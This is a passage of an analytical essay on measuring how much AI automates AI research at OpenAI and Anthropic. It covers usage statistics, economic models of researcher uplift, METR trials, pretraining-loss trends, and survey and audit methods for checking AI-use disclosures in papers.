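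| Human intervention in over half of successful tasks, over six months | Successful tasks where a person intervened at least once | Successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | An AI classifier |

The 3.1 figure is equivalent to about one agent running around the clock for every person working an eight-hour day. As recently as May, agents ran for less time in total than people worked.

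AI use varies widely among OpenAI's researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, while those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A total for the whole organisation may therefore mostly reflect its heaviest users. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the median researcher may not be someone who designs experiments.

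OpenAI released new figures on 18 November. According to The Rundown AI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. Udinmwen puts the top researchers' use at up to $23,000 a day. The median value had quadrupled since August, while running time had not quite doubled. Newer models may do more per hour, but they may also simply cost more. Because OpenAI values usage at list prices, a more expensive model raises the figure even if researchers use it the same way.

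### Who does the planning at OpenAI

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. Every category had grown by August, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning still accounted for very little of the output.

The small share of planning tokens is weak evidence that people make nearly all the important decisions, although OpenAI does say that people still set its research priorities. An agent might write 100,000 tokens of code to carry out an experiment and 200 tokens to recommend which experiment to run, so planning would account for about 0.2% of the output even if the agent had made every decision. Changes in the share over time are more useful than the share itself, because a sharp rise in planning tokens would at least suggest that researchers had begun asking agents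 for a different kind of help.

Interviews provide better evidence about where ideas come from. For the November report, OpenAI staff credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Interviewees still complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", but one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Like the first-authorship indicator that Toner and colleagues suggested, the interviews trace particular improvements to whoever thought of them. However, they cover only a few ideas, and OpenAI benefits commercially if people believe that Codex helped to design its best model.

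A more unusual sign of AI's contribution is a drop in requests for human help at OpenAI. The number of posts in one of its main internal technical-support channels fell during 2026, and as far as the company knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. Attendance also fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. Staff had no reason to think of the posts as a measure of AI use, so exaggeration isn't a concern. The decline might be partly due to more reliable infrastructure, but it would be hard to explain if agents weren't useful for troubleshooting.

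### How often agents need help

OpenAI estimated how well agents do real research tasks by having an AI classifier examine researchers' requests, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

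Interventions vary widely in importance. In the arithmetic example, telling the agent which folder to use would count as one intervention, and so would the researcher's discovery that test problems had slipped into the training data. The frequency of interventions measures how often agents needed a person, but not how much that person contributed. OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those probably include much exploratory research, where it can take months to learn whether an idea works.

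The November figures show how often agents finished a task without anyone stepping in. Between March and October, that rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed over the period.

A change in the mix of delegated tasks can have a large effect on the success rate. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks and agents finish 46 of them. The researchers then learn to recognise 30 of the tasks that agents would fail and do those themselves. Agents still finish 46 tasks, but now out of 70, so the success rate rises from 46% to 66% although the agents haven't improved. Conversely, as agents get better, researchers may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. Grouping tasks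 by length reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because some four-hour tasks are much harder for AI than others.

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. If a team's output is proportional to its size, someone who gives this answer believes that 60% of the team with agents would produce as much as the whole team without them, so agents would multiply each person's output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Someone who expected agents to quadruple each person's output, as the median respondent in Anthropic's poll did, should have been willing to give up 75%.

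The gap between 1.7 and 4 probably comes more from the questions than from differences between the companies. A person deciding which colleagues to lose will think about their expertise, ideas and whatever else agents can't replace. Respondents may also have compared frontier agents with weaker AI rather than no AI. Still, people have to consider what they would lose when answering a question about a trade-off, but not when estimating their own productivity, so I would give the lower figure more weight as an estimate of what agents are worth to a team.

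### Comparing one company with another

Google's most widely quoted figure is AI's share of its new code. *GPT-5.5 drops, DeepSeek V4 opens the floodgates* (2026), a news digest, reports that Google put the share at 75% in April. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 50%, also from 2026. If Google counted in the same way both times, the share rose quickly. But the figure covers all of Google, not just its AI research division, Google DeepMind, so it doesn't measure AI R&D automation. Google's "new code" may also differ from the merged code that Anthropic counts, so forecasters can't tell which company has automated more by comparing Google's 75% with Anthropic's 80%.

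Some of OpenAI's other figures are even easier to misread. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that Codex produced 99.8% of OpenAI employees' output tokens, compared with 63% at outside organisations and 16.5% for individual users. These are shares of the text each group got from Codex and ChatGPT combined, so the 99.8% shows that OpenAI's staff have switched from a chatbot to an agent, not that AI does 99.8% of their work. OpenAI also found that median use in its research department, measured in output tokens, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Agents write far more text than chatbots do for the same request, so part of that increase comes from the switch to agents.

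Trends within one company are more reliable, if it keeps its method the same. The share of AI R&D work that Claude led at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finished alone doubled in seven months. Both suggest that AI took on much more of the research during 2026. But a forecaster can't average the two figures, because Anthropic's is a share of all its AI R&D work, while OpenAI's is a share of only the tasks that researchers delegated. Finishing half of the delegated work alone would mean that OpenAI's agents did 10% of all the work unaided if researchers delegated 20% of it, but 40% if they delegated 80%.

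## What a share of the work says about the speed of research

AI can write most of a company's code without making its research much faster. Suppose a team used to write 100,000 lines of code a month, and AI now writes 80% of the total. The total could still be 100,000 lines, or it could be five times as large if people write as much as before and AI adds another 400,000. To estimate speed, a forecaster also needs to know how much the total has grown and how much the research depends on code.

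### From code output to researcher uplift

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes this estimate for Anthropic in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (July 2026). Kwa starts from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person and assumes, to begin with, that the new lines are as good as the old ones. The simplest model is what economists call a Cobb-Douglas production function:

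research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

"Other work" covers thinking, experiments, writing and communication. The exponent β (beta) is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one-half, roughly the median view among the people Kwa asked. If AI multiplies code output by *M* and doesn't help with the other work at all, researcher uplift, *U*, is:

*U* = *M*^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

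Each doubling of code multiplies research output by only about 1.41, because the number of ideas and experiments stays the same. An eightfold increase in code is three doublings, so it multiplies output by about 2.83.

The uplift depends heavily on β. It would be 1.9 if coding took 30% of researchers' time and 4.3 if it took 70%. Kwa admits substantial uncertainty about β but keeps it at one-half throughout.

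The answer depends much less on how easily code can substitute for other work. To test this, Kwa uses a more general function, called CES for "constant elasticity of substitution":

research output = [β × (code)^ρ + (1 − β) × (other work)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The new parameter, σ (sigma), measures how easily code and other work can substitute for each other. When it is low, more of one is little use without more of the other. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ equals 1.

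Researchers may also change how much time they spend coding, so code output can rise by more or less than the speed of coding. Let *g* be how many times more code a person produces per hour with AI. If researchers divide their time in the way that gets the most research done, then:

*U* = [β × *g*^(σ − 1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ − 1)) and *M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ − 1)

Anthropic hasn't published *g* but has published *M*, so one can solve the two equations for *g* and *U* at any given σ. When σ is 2, for example, the equations become *U* = (*g* + 1)/2 and 8 = *g*²/*U*, which gives a *g* of about 4.8 and an uplift of about 2.9. The table shows Kwa's results for several values of σ.

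| σ | Code per hour, compared with before AI (*g*) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is little use on its own, researchers move their time to other work. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding enormously faster, which would also free a lot of time for everything else. If code substitutes easily for other work, researchers spend nearly all day coding, and a much smaller speed-up would explain the eightfold rise. The first case has a larger coding speed-up and the second has easier substitution, and these two effects almost cancel out.

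They cancel so closely only because 8 happens to be near *e*² (about 7.39), where the first-order effect of σ is zero. If code output rose to 30 times its old level, values of σ from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from 3.5 to 8.5. The method will therefore become less reliable if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

The eightfold rise is also evidence against the view that coding hardly matters because the rest of research is a strict bottleneck. If it were, even instant coding would only let researchers spend all their time on the other half of the job, so they could do twice as much of it and would need only twice as much code.

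### From researcher uplift to R&D speed-up

Faster researchers still have to wait for computing power to test their ideas. Kwa takes a formula for this from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

R&D speed-up = (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

Labour here is the researcher uplift, 2.83. Computing power stays at 1 to separate the effect of AI from that of buying more chips. Eight times as much code therefore makes research about 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). Doubling the speed would require an uplift of about 3.5, which in the simple model means more than 12 times as much code.

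The next table applies both formulas to three imaginary teams that each wrote 100 lines a day before AI.

| Lines now written by AI | Lines now written by people | AI's share | Code output (*M*) | Researcher uplift | R&D speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 80% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 | 100 | 80% | 5 | 2.24 | 1.56 |
| 640 | 160 | 80% | 8 | 2.83 | 1.77 |

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview (the document that accompanies a model's release) that its acceleration was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling", and that the gains were mainly in carrying out engineering, not in research judgement. Kwa thinks the two estimates differ mostly because researcher uplift and R&D speed-up are different quantities, so uplift can be above 2 while speed-up is below 2.

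Still, 1.77 is not obviously "well short" of 2. Timing may explain the rest of the difference. Code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. The same formulas convert these to speed-ups of about 1.3 and 1.6. Anthropic's position has since changed. According to Cotra, the company wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra argues that it already has.

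Cotra also works backwards from METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Better software and more computing power for training both improve models. If software alone accounts for the acceleration, it must be advancing roughly two to three times as fast. Labour and computing for experiments matter about equally in finding software improvements, so labour must have grown by the square of that factor, to four to nine times its earlier level. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to perhaps ten times.

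Under Kwa's formula, an uplift of only 3.5 is enough to double the speed of research, while Redwood Research's earlier guess was five. So even someone who knew the exact researcher uplift at Anthropic would be unsure how much faster its research was going. Computing power could also become a tighter limit later. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a twofold acceleration from extra labour rules out the strongest versions of this bottleneck, but not one that takes effect as labour grows further.

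Research can be fast even when the R&D speed-up is low, because growth in computing power also raises research input. According to Kwa, computing power is tripling every year, which multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year under the same formula. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, AI research would be about five times as fast, but AI assistance would account for only a doubling.

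### How large the errors could be

The easiest objection to measure is that AI writes wordier code. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Adjusting for the central estimate would reduce Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. Kwa argues that the true factor is unlikely to be much larger than 2, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was only 2.5 times the old level. Newer models don't seem much wordier, so wordiness can't explain most of the later rise to eight times.

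Researchers may also produce working code that has little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. If AI makes such code more than 20 times faster to write, people will write a lot of it even if it is only 5% to 20% as valuable as their usual code. In an MIT study of 100,000 software developers, the amount of code rose 17-fold while the amount of software rose by only about 30%, according to DeepTech深科技's *MIT追踪10万名开发者，揭示了AI编程的转化真相* (2026).

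A third problem is that the model assumes researchers divide their time sensibly. They may spend too long directing coding agents because it is fun or the company encourages it. Kwa does not estimate the size of this effect but expects it to get worse as uplift grows.

The estimate may also be too low. The model assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise to 3.22. Code output was also still growing during the quarter Anthropic measured, and may have passed ten times the old level by the end.

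| Assumption | Researcher uplift | R&D speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Eight times as much code, all equally useful | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| AI speeds up important code much less than routine code | 2.33–2.66 | 1.6–1.7 |
| As above, and AI's code is 1.83 times as wordy | 1.84–2.08 | 1.4–1.5 |
| Only 2.5 times as much useful code | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| AI also makes other work 1.3 times as productive | 3.22 | 1.9 |
| Ten times as much code | 3.16 | 1.9 |

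The fourth row is based on a comment on Kwa's draft by Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, who suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Kwa considers an uplift below 2 unlikely and estimates about 2.5. No assumption in the table is enough on its own for AI to double the speed of research, but the last two combined would be. Rush's broader objection is that no single metric can settle the question, and the gap between 1.3 and 1.9 supports it.

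### What developers believe and what trials find

People are bad at judging how much faster AI makes them, so asking researchers directly is not a reliable substitute for this modelling. In METR's trial, 16 experienced open-source developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Afterwards the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Some of the developers had written more lines of code with AI even though the work slowed down.

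Those results are for the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February 2026 update, METR reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

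METR considers even these results unreliable, largely because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, and METR believes the true speed-up was larger than its estimates. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to record.

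METR has since tried other methods, including one that used records of coding-agent sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. METR estimated that tasks done with the agent would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. This estimate is a soft upper limit on uplift, because people choose tasks that suit the agent and might not have done some of them without it.

In a METR survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only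 about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample wasn't representative.

The newest design avoids the problem of unwilling participants by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that better models help more with research engineering, but the study compares only the two models, so it can't show how much either improves on working without AI.

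Self-reports therefore seem more reliable about the direction of change than about its size. Cotra mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff of a roughly 12-fold uplift, close to Cotra's own rough figure of ten. The agreement is weak support, though, because nobody has tested whether people can judge a 12-fold change any better than a 20% one.

### A check from pretraining loss

Another approach is to look at whether the models are improving faster, rather than at what researchers do. One measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model, after its first stage of training, predicts text it hasn't seen. If a model gave each correct next token a probability of one-half, its loss would be the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, and its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, would be 2. Lower values are better for both.

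In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published these measurements for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), so that AI companies could base shared safety limits on them. The test data came from OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

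This doesn't mean that research became seven times as fast. The earlier rate was low partly because OpenAI was making progress in other ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. The gains came from later stages of training, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

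Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures, both capability indexes, stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss did not. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing more text before they answer.

Several things besides automation could also have made loss fall faster:

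- **A delayed scale-up.** A post by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research, and unused computing capacity, within a few months.
- **Better data.** Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. More or better code in the training data would be especially helpful on a test made of code.
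- **Measurement.** The test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokens tend to be longer and harder to predict, so without a correction, progress before 2026 would look slower than it was.

The delayed scale-up is the most serious of these because it explains the timing. It also fits OpenAI's interviews, in which staff described AI contributing to key pretraining insights only for GPT-6.2 Astra. Automation may still have mattered a lot, since agents could have helped people test and apply their stored-up ideas much faster. The loss record is therefore good evidence that pretraining sped up, but weak evidence of how much AI contributed to the speed-up.

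A one-off gain from reinforcement learning might also explain Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. After METR published its assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had also started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Coding agents were too weak to cause that speedup, and Anthropic may have had the same gain later. Epoch AI also found that three of four capability measures accelerated around the time that reasoning models appeared.

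METR partly agrees. As Lorica notes, it thinks factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025 than now, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration, so outsiders can't judge how well they answer this objection. Anthropic has since published its own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so the curve can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the acceleration.

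### What this means for AI-use statements

Kwa's calculation needs the growth in output and the share of time that researchers used to spend on the task. An AI-use statement normally contains neither number. If AI increased one author's code output by 10% and another's to eight times its previous level, each paper would count as one "yes", although Kwa's formulas give R&D speed-ups of about 1.03 and 1.77.

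The share of papers that report AI use also becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. Suppose the ratio of papers with AI to papers without it doubles every six months. The share would go from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. A forecaster who saw these shrinking gains might conclude that automation was slowing down, even if each paper relied on AI more heavily than the last. This has already happened with code at Anthropic, where AI wrote most of the code before output per person more than tripled. It may also be happening with machine learning papers. All 160 of the ICLR 2027 statements that Leysen and colleagues read reported some use of AI, so the share among them can't rise any further, though the level of use they describe can still change.

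Statements also appear well after the work they describe. If a researcher did the coding in November 2025 and published in June 2026, the statement would accurately describe a project from when Anthropic's code output was 2.5 times its old level, but by publication that output had reached eight times the old level. Projects also take different lengths of time, so the papers from any one month describe work spread over a year or more. A sudden change such as the break in OpenAI's loss record would look gradual, and nobody could date it from the statements. Mathematics preprints have a shorter delay when models produce results within hours, but they are unusual.

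AI-use statements are most useful for answering forecasting questions about adoption. For example, they could directly settle whether more than half of the papers at a particular conference will report AI help with code in 2028, if the disclosure rule stays the same. They can also show which tasks authors report handing over to AI, and roughly in what order. Even incomplete records can show that AI is being used for a task at all. If several careful teams report that an agent ran their experiments, a forecaster who thought this was years away should reconsider.

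Records of AI use are much less useful for questions about pace, such as when AI will double the speed of AI research or whether progress will keep accelerating. A rise in reported use should change such a forecast only a little, because it is compatible with almost any speed-up. A very low rate of use would be more informative if the records were complete, since AI can't speed up research much if hardly anyone uses it. But use is so under-reported that a low disclosure rate doesn't show that use is low.

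Public research contests come closer to connecting AI's contribution with the speed of research. METR's *Notes* describes an April 2026 project that classified human and agent contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model in the least time. Each new record has a known contributor and a measured gain, so a forecaster can see how much of the improvement came from agents. But the target is fixed and the experiments are short, so the results give little evidence about AI's contribution to choosing what to research.

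## Ways to make disclosure data reliable

Reported AI use can soar while actual use grows slowly, because the number of reports also depends on how willing authors are to make them. Let *u* be the share of papers whose authors used AI, *s* the chance that authors who used it disclose it, and *f* the chance that authors who didn't use it report that they did. The disclosure rate, *D*, is then:

*D* = *u* × *s* + (1 − *u*) × *f*

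In the table, nobody makes a false report, so *f* is zero and *D* is just *u* × *s*.

| | First year | Later year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers whose authors used AI (*u*) | 60% | 80% | 1.33 times |
| Chance that a user discloses (*s*) | 5% | 40% | 8 times |
| Disclosure rate (*D*) | 3% | 32% | 10.7 times |

Use grew by a third, while the disclosure rate grew more than tenfold. The 32% alone isn't enough to tell how much of the growth came from increased use, because 32% would also result if 40% of authors used AI and 80% of those disclosed it. Dividing *D*, the share of authors who disclose AI use, by *s*, the share of AI users who disclose it, gives the true rate of use, but *s* has to come from a source other than the disclosure statements.

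A single measurement of *s* isn't enough either, because *s* differs between tasks and between people. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) cites a small sample of disclosures in which about 80% of authors reported proofreading or editing and 3.5% reported generating text, a ratio of 23 to 1. In a 2025 survey by Springer Nature, 28% of researchers had used AI for editing and 8% for drafting, a ratio of only 3.5 to 1. If both sources are roughly right, authors who generate text with AI are about 15% as likely to disclose it as those who edit with it. Respondents to the same survey said that about half of their AI use went undisclosed, and over three-quarters among PhD students and early-career researchers. The disclosure rate could therefore fall simply because junior authors wrote more of the papers.

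False reports distort the data most when the reported use is rare. Suppose agents ran the experiments for 2% of papers, authors disclose this in a tenth of those papers, and authors wrongly report it in 1% of all other papers. About 1.2% of papers would then report this use, and about five-sixths of those reports would be false.

But if *s* is high, its exact value hardly matters. A rise in *s* from 90% to 95% would exaggerate the growth in use by less than 6%.

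### A compulsory answer

Journals could add a required field on AI use to the submission form, with "no use" as one of the options. A recorded "no" is more useful than a missing statement because somebody can check it.

Labelling a disclosure field compulsory doesn't ensure that people fill it in. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites a survey at a UK business school in which 74% of students had not completed the mandatory AI declaration on their coursework coversheet. Submission software can refuse an incomplete form, but an author in a hurry may then click "no" even if they used AI, which replaces a visible gap with a false record.

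Authors may also have forgotten how they used AI. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites an experiment in which people generated ideas and wrote, sometimes with AI, and were tested a week later. They often misremembered which ideas and sentences were their own, especially if they had done part of the task with AI and part without. Authors filling in a submission form may have to remember work from a year earlier. With an "I don't know" option, those who can't remember would at least not be counted as "no".

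To test whether a better form improves AI-use statements, Ahmetoglu and colleagues asked 31 academic authors to write one unaided and then with DAISY, a form that takes authors through possible uses and drafts the statement for them. The DAISY statements were 127 characters longer on average and met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness. Authors were no less comfortable with them, and liked them best when they could edit the draft. However, nobody compared the statements with what the authors had actually done, so the trial doesn't show whether the added detail is accurate.

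### Tasks and degrees of human involvement

A single yes-or-no answer also doesn't distinguish spelling correction from automated experiments. Company filings show how misleading such grouping can be. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) compares US companies' regulatory filings from 2017–2022 with those from 2023–2025. Passages about AI grew about sixfold, but passages describing AI that the company was using grew only about threefold. Counting every mention of AI would have overstated the growth in reported use by a factor of about two.

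A grid would avoid this by listing research tasks in rows and degrees of human involvement in columns. Mohapatra and Pruthi used such a grid, with 21 tasks, in their survey and suggest basing disclosure rules on the ratings. Disclosure would be mandatory for tasks that scored at least 3.5 out of 5, recommended for those between 2.5 and 3.5, and optional for the rest. In their template, authors also list the mandatory tasks for which they did not use AI. In their own paper, they disclose using Claude Code to extract statements faster and state that they did not use AI to generate synthetic data, develop theory or propose hypotheses.

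But only those three tasks are mandatory. Writing code and designing experiments would be recommended, so a missing answer for either would still be ambiguous, and these are two of the tasks that matter most to forecasts of AI R&D automation. A journal that wanted useful statistics would have to make both mandatory.

The survey's columns should also separate how much of a task AI did from how closely people checked it. High human involvement means that the author does most of the task *and* closely supervises the AI system, while low involvement means the opposite of both. Neither description fits a case where an agent wrote all the code and a researcher checked every line. Two short questions per task would solve this but would make the form longer.

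Specific disclosure fields may also make authors more honest. *The Disclosure Tax* recommends a plain acknowledgement of ordinary help, and a separate, careful sentence about AI's intellectual contribution only if it made one. Authors who worry that readers will credit AI with their ideas could then disclose ordinary help without giving that impression.

### Keeping the answers away from editors

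Authors have less reason to hide AI use if disclosing it can't affect whether a journal accepts their paper. The publisher could collect the disclosure form on a separate system, keep it from editors and reviewers, and release only totals. In the earlier example, even a selfish author whose agent ran the experiments would then do better by answering honestly.

Mohapatra and Pruthi propose hiding only the disclosures about language help during review, because these can reveal that an author isn't a native English speaker and expose the paper to bias. They want reviewers to see disclosures about mandatory tasks. Reviewers have good reason to know that an agent ran an experiment, since they may want to check it more carefully. A journal could meet both needs by requiring authors to describe the agent in the methods section and collecting the statistical form separately. But authors who hide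 the agent from reviewers would then have to trust the publisher not to compare the two.

Authors' trust that their answers will stay confidential is fragile. A publisher that learned of serious misconduct from a confidential form would be under pressure to act on it, and one such case could ruin the response rate. Authors might trust an independent body more to hold the data. A journal could also test whether secrecy matters by telling a random half of its authors that editors will see their answers and the other half that editors won't. The difference in declared AI use between the two groups would indicate how much fear of the editor suppresses disclosure.

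### Checking statements against logs

An audit can measure *s* and *f* directly. An auditor would pick papers at random, ask for the authors' usage logs and code histories, and compare them with the statements.

Suppose a journal receives 10,000 papers and 32% report AI use. The auditor checks 200 papers that report it and 200 that don't. Logs confirm the use in 98% of the first group and reveal use in 70% of the second. The true rate of use is then:

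0.32 × 0.98 + 0.68 × 0.70 = 0.79

AI was used by 79%, and 31.4% both used it and reported it, so *s* is about 40%. Of the 21% who did not use AI, 0.6 points reported using it, so *f* is about 3%. The sampling error on the 79% is four to five points either way, so 400 audits would be enough for a useful estimate for the whole journal, but not for each of 21 tasks.

Nobody appears to have published an audit like this for research papers. The closest trial concerns people who are paid to take part in studies on Prolific. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They looked for messages sent while someone was completing a study, and had an AI model judge whether ChatGPT had contributed to the answers. 68.4% of the participants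 had used it this way at some point, but it had contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. The 5% of people who used it most accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

The two percentages show why an auditor must decide in advance whether to count people or pieces of work. If a few laboratories do most of the automated research, a small random sample of papers could miss them, so the auditor should check more papers from places where heavy AI use is likely.

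The trial also shows how incomplete logs can be. Of 2,884 people who qualified for the original study, 767 donated their ChatGPT history, and only 425, about 15% of those who qualified, later supplied their Prolific records as well. Among the 408 whose data Sehgal and colleagues could use, 76.5% also used other chatbots more than once a month, and the researchers had no logs from those chatbots. The AI model agreed with a human judge on 88 of 100 sampled submissions.

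Disclosures in research papers would be harder to check this way. A Prolific study lasts minutes, so the researchers could match submissions to ChatGPT messages by time, but more than 40% of the submissions that overlapped with ChatGPT use still turned out not to be assisted. A paper takes months, during which its authors may use several AI systems for several projects. They could also delete conversations or use a private account. A journal could require authors to cooperate, but those with the most to hide might then submit elsewhere.

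Sometimes a follow-up question is enough to get an accurate disclosure. Kretschmer reports on a SODA submission whose authors confirmed, in reply to reviewers, that language models had written all of it and that they themselves had never read it. They were testing whether such a paper could get past human referees.

### Surveys that hide individual answers

Some survey methods estimate how common a behaviour is without revealing who does it. The best known is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. Each respondent privately uses a random device to select one of two statements, such as "An agent ran experiments for my last paper" or "No agent ran experiments for my last paper", and answers only "true" or "false". The researcher never learns which statement the respondent answered.

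Suppose the device picks the first statement 70% of the time, and the true share of authors who used an agent is *π*. The share who answer "true" is:

0.7*π* + 0.3(1 − *π*)

If 46% answer "true", then 0.46 = 0.3 + 0.4*π*, so *π* is 40%. With 1,000 respondents, the sampling error is nearly eight percentage points either way, compared with three for a direct question. The researcher needs about six and a half times as many people to match the precision of a direct question.

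*Unraveling honest responding*, a review of ways to get truthful answers to sensitive questions, describes an easier version that uses a 40-card Spanish deck. The 20% of people who draw a 1 or 2 must answer "yes", the 20% who draw a 3 or 4 must answer "no", and the other 60% answer truthfully. If the true rate were 40%, 44% of answers would be "yes". This version needs only about three times as many people as a direct question.

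The method fails if people break the rules. Someone who has never used an agent may refuse to say "yes" just because a card tells them to. If half of those told to say "yes" refused, the researcher would estimate 23% instead of 40%.

Careless answers, by contrast, inflate estimates of rare behaviours. In Warner's version, if the true rate were 2% and a tenth of respondents answered at random, the estimate would be nearly 7%. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) develops a correction for this in a related method, but forecasters should still be wary of using these techniques to look for the first few fully automated papers.

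In a list experiment, the researcher gives half of the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one. People report only how many of the statements are true of them. If the average is 1.20 for the short list and 1.34 for the long one, about 14% of people must have counted the sensitive statement.

Sehgal and colleagues compared this method with a direct question in a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers. When asked directly, 11.3% admitted using AI on a study. The list experiment's estimate was 14.2%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The list estimate was also less precise. Its confidence interval was 1.6 times as wide, even though it used four times as many respondents.

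Both figures are far below the 68.4% in the logs, but the groups differ. Everyone who donated logs used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of the survey group. If the weekly users in the survey group behaved like the donors, at least 43% of the whole group had used AI on a study, three times the list estimate. Anonymity therefore can't fix all underreporting. Only 13.5% of the donors had used AI on at least 2% of their submissions, so many people may have forgotten an isolated case or thought it didn't count.

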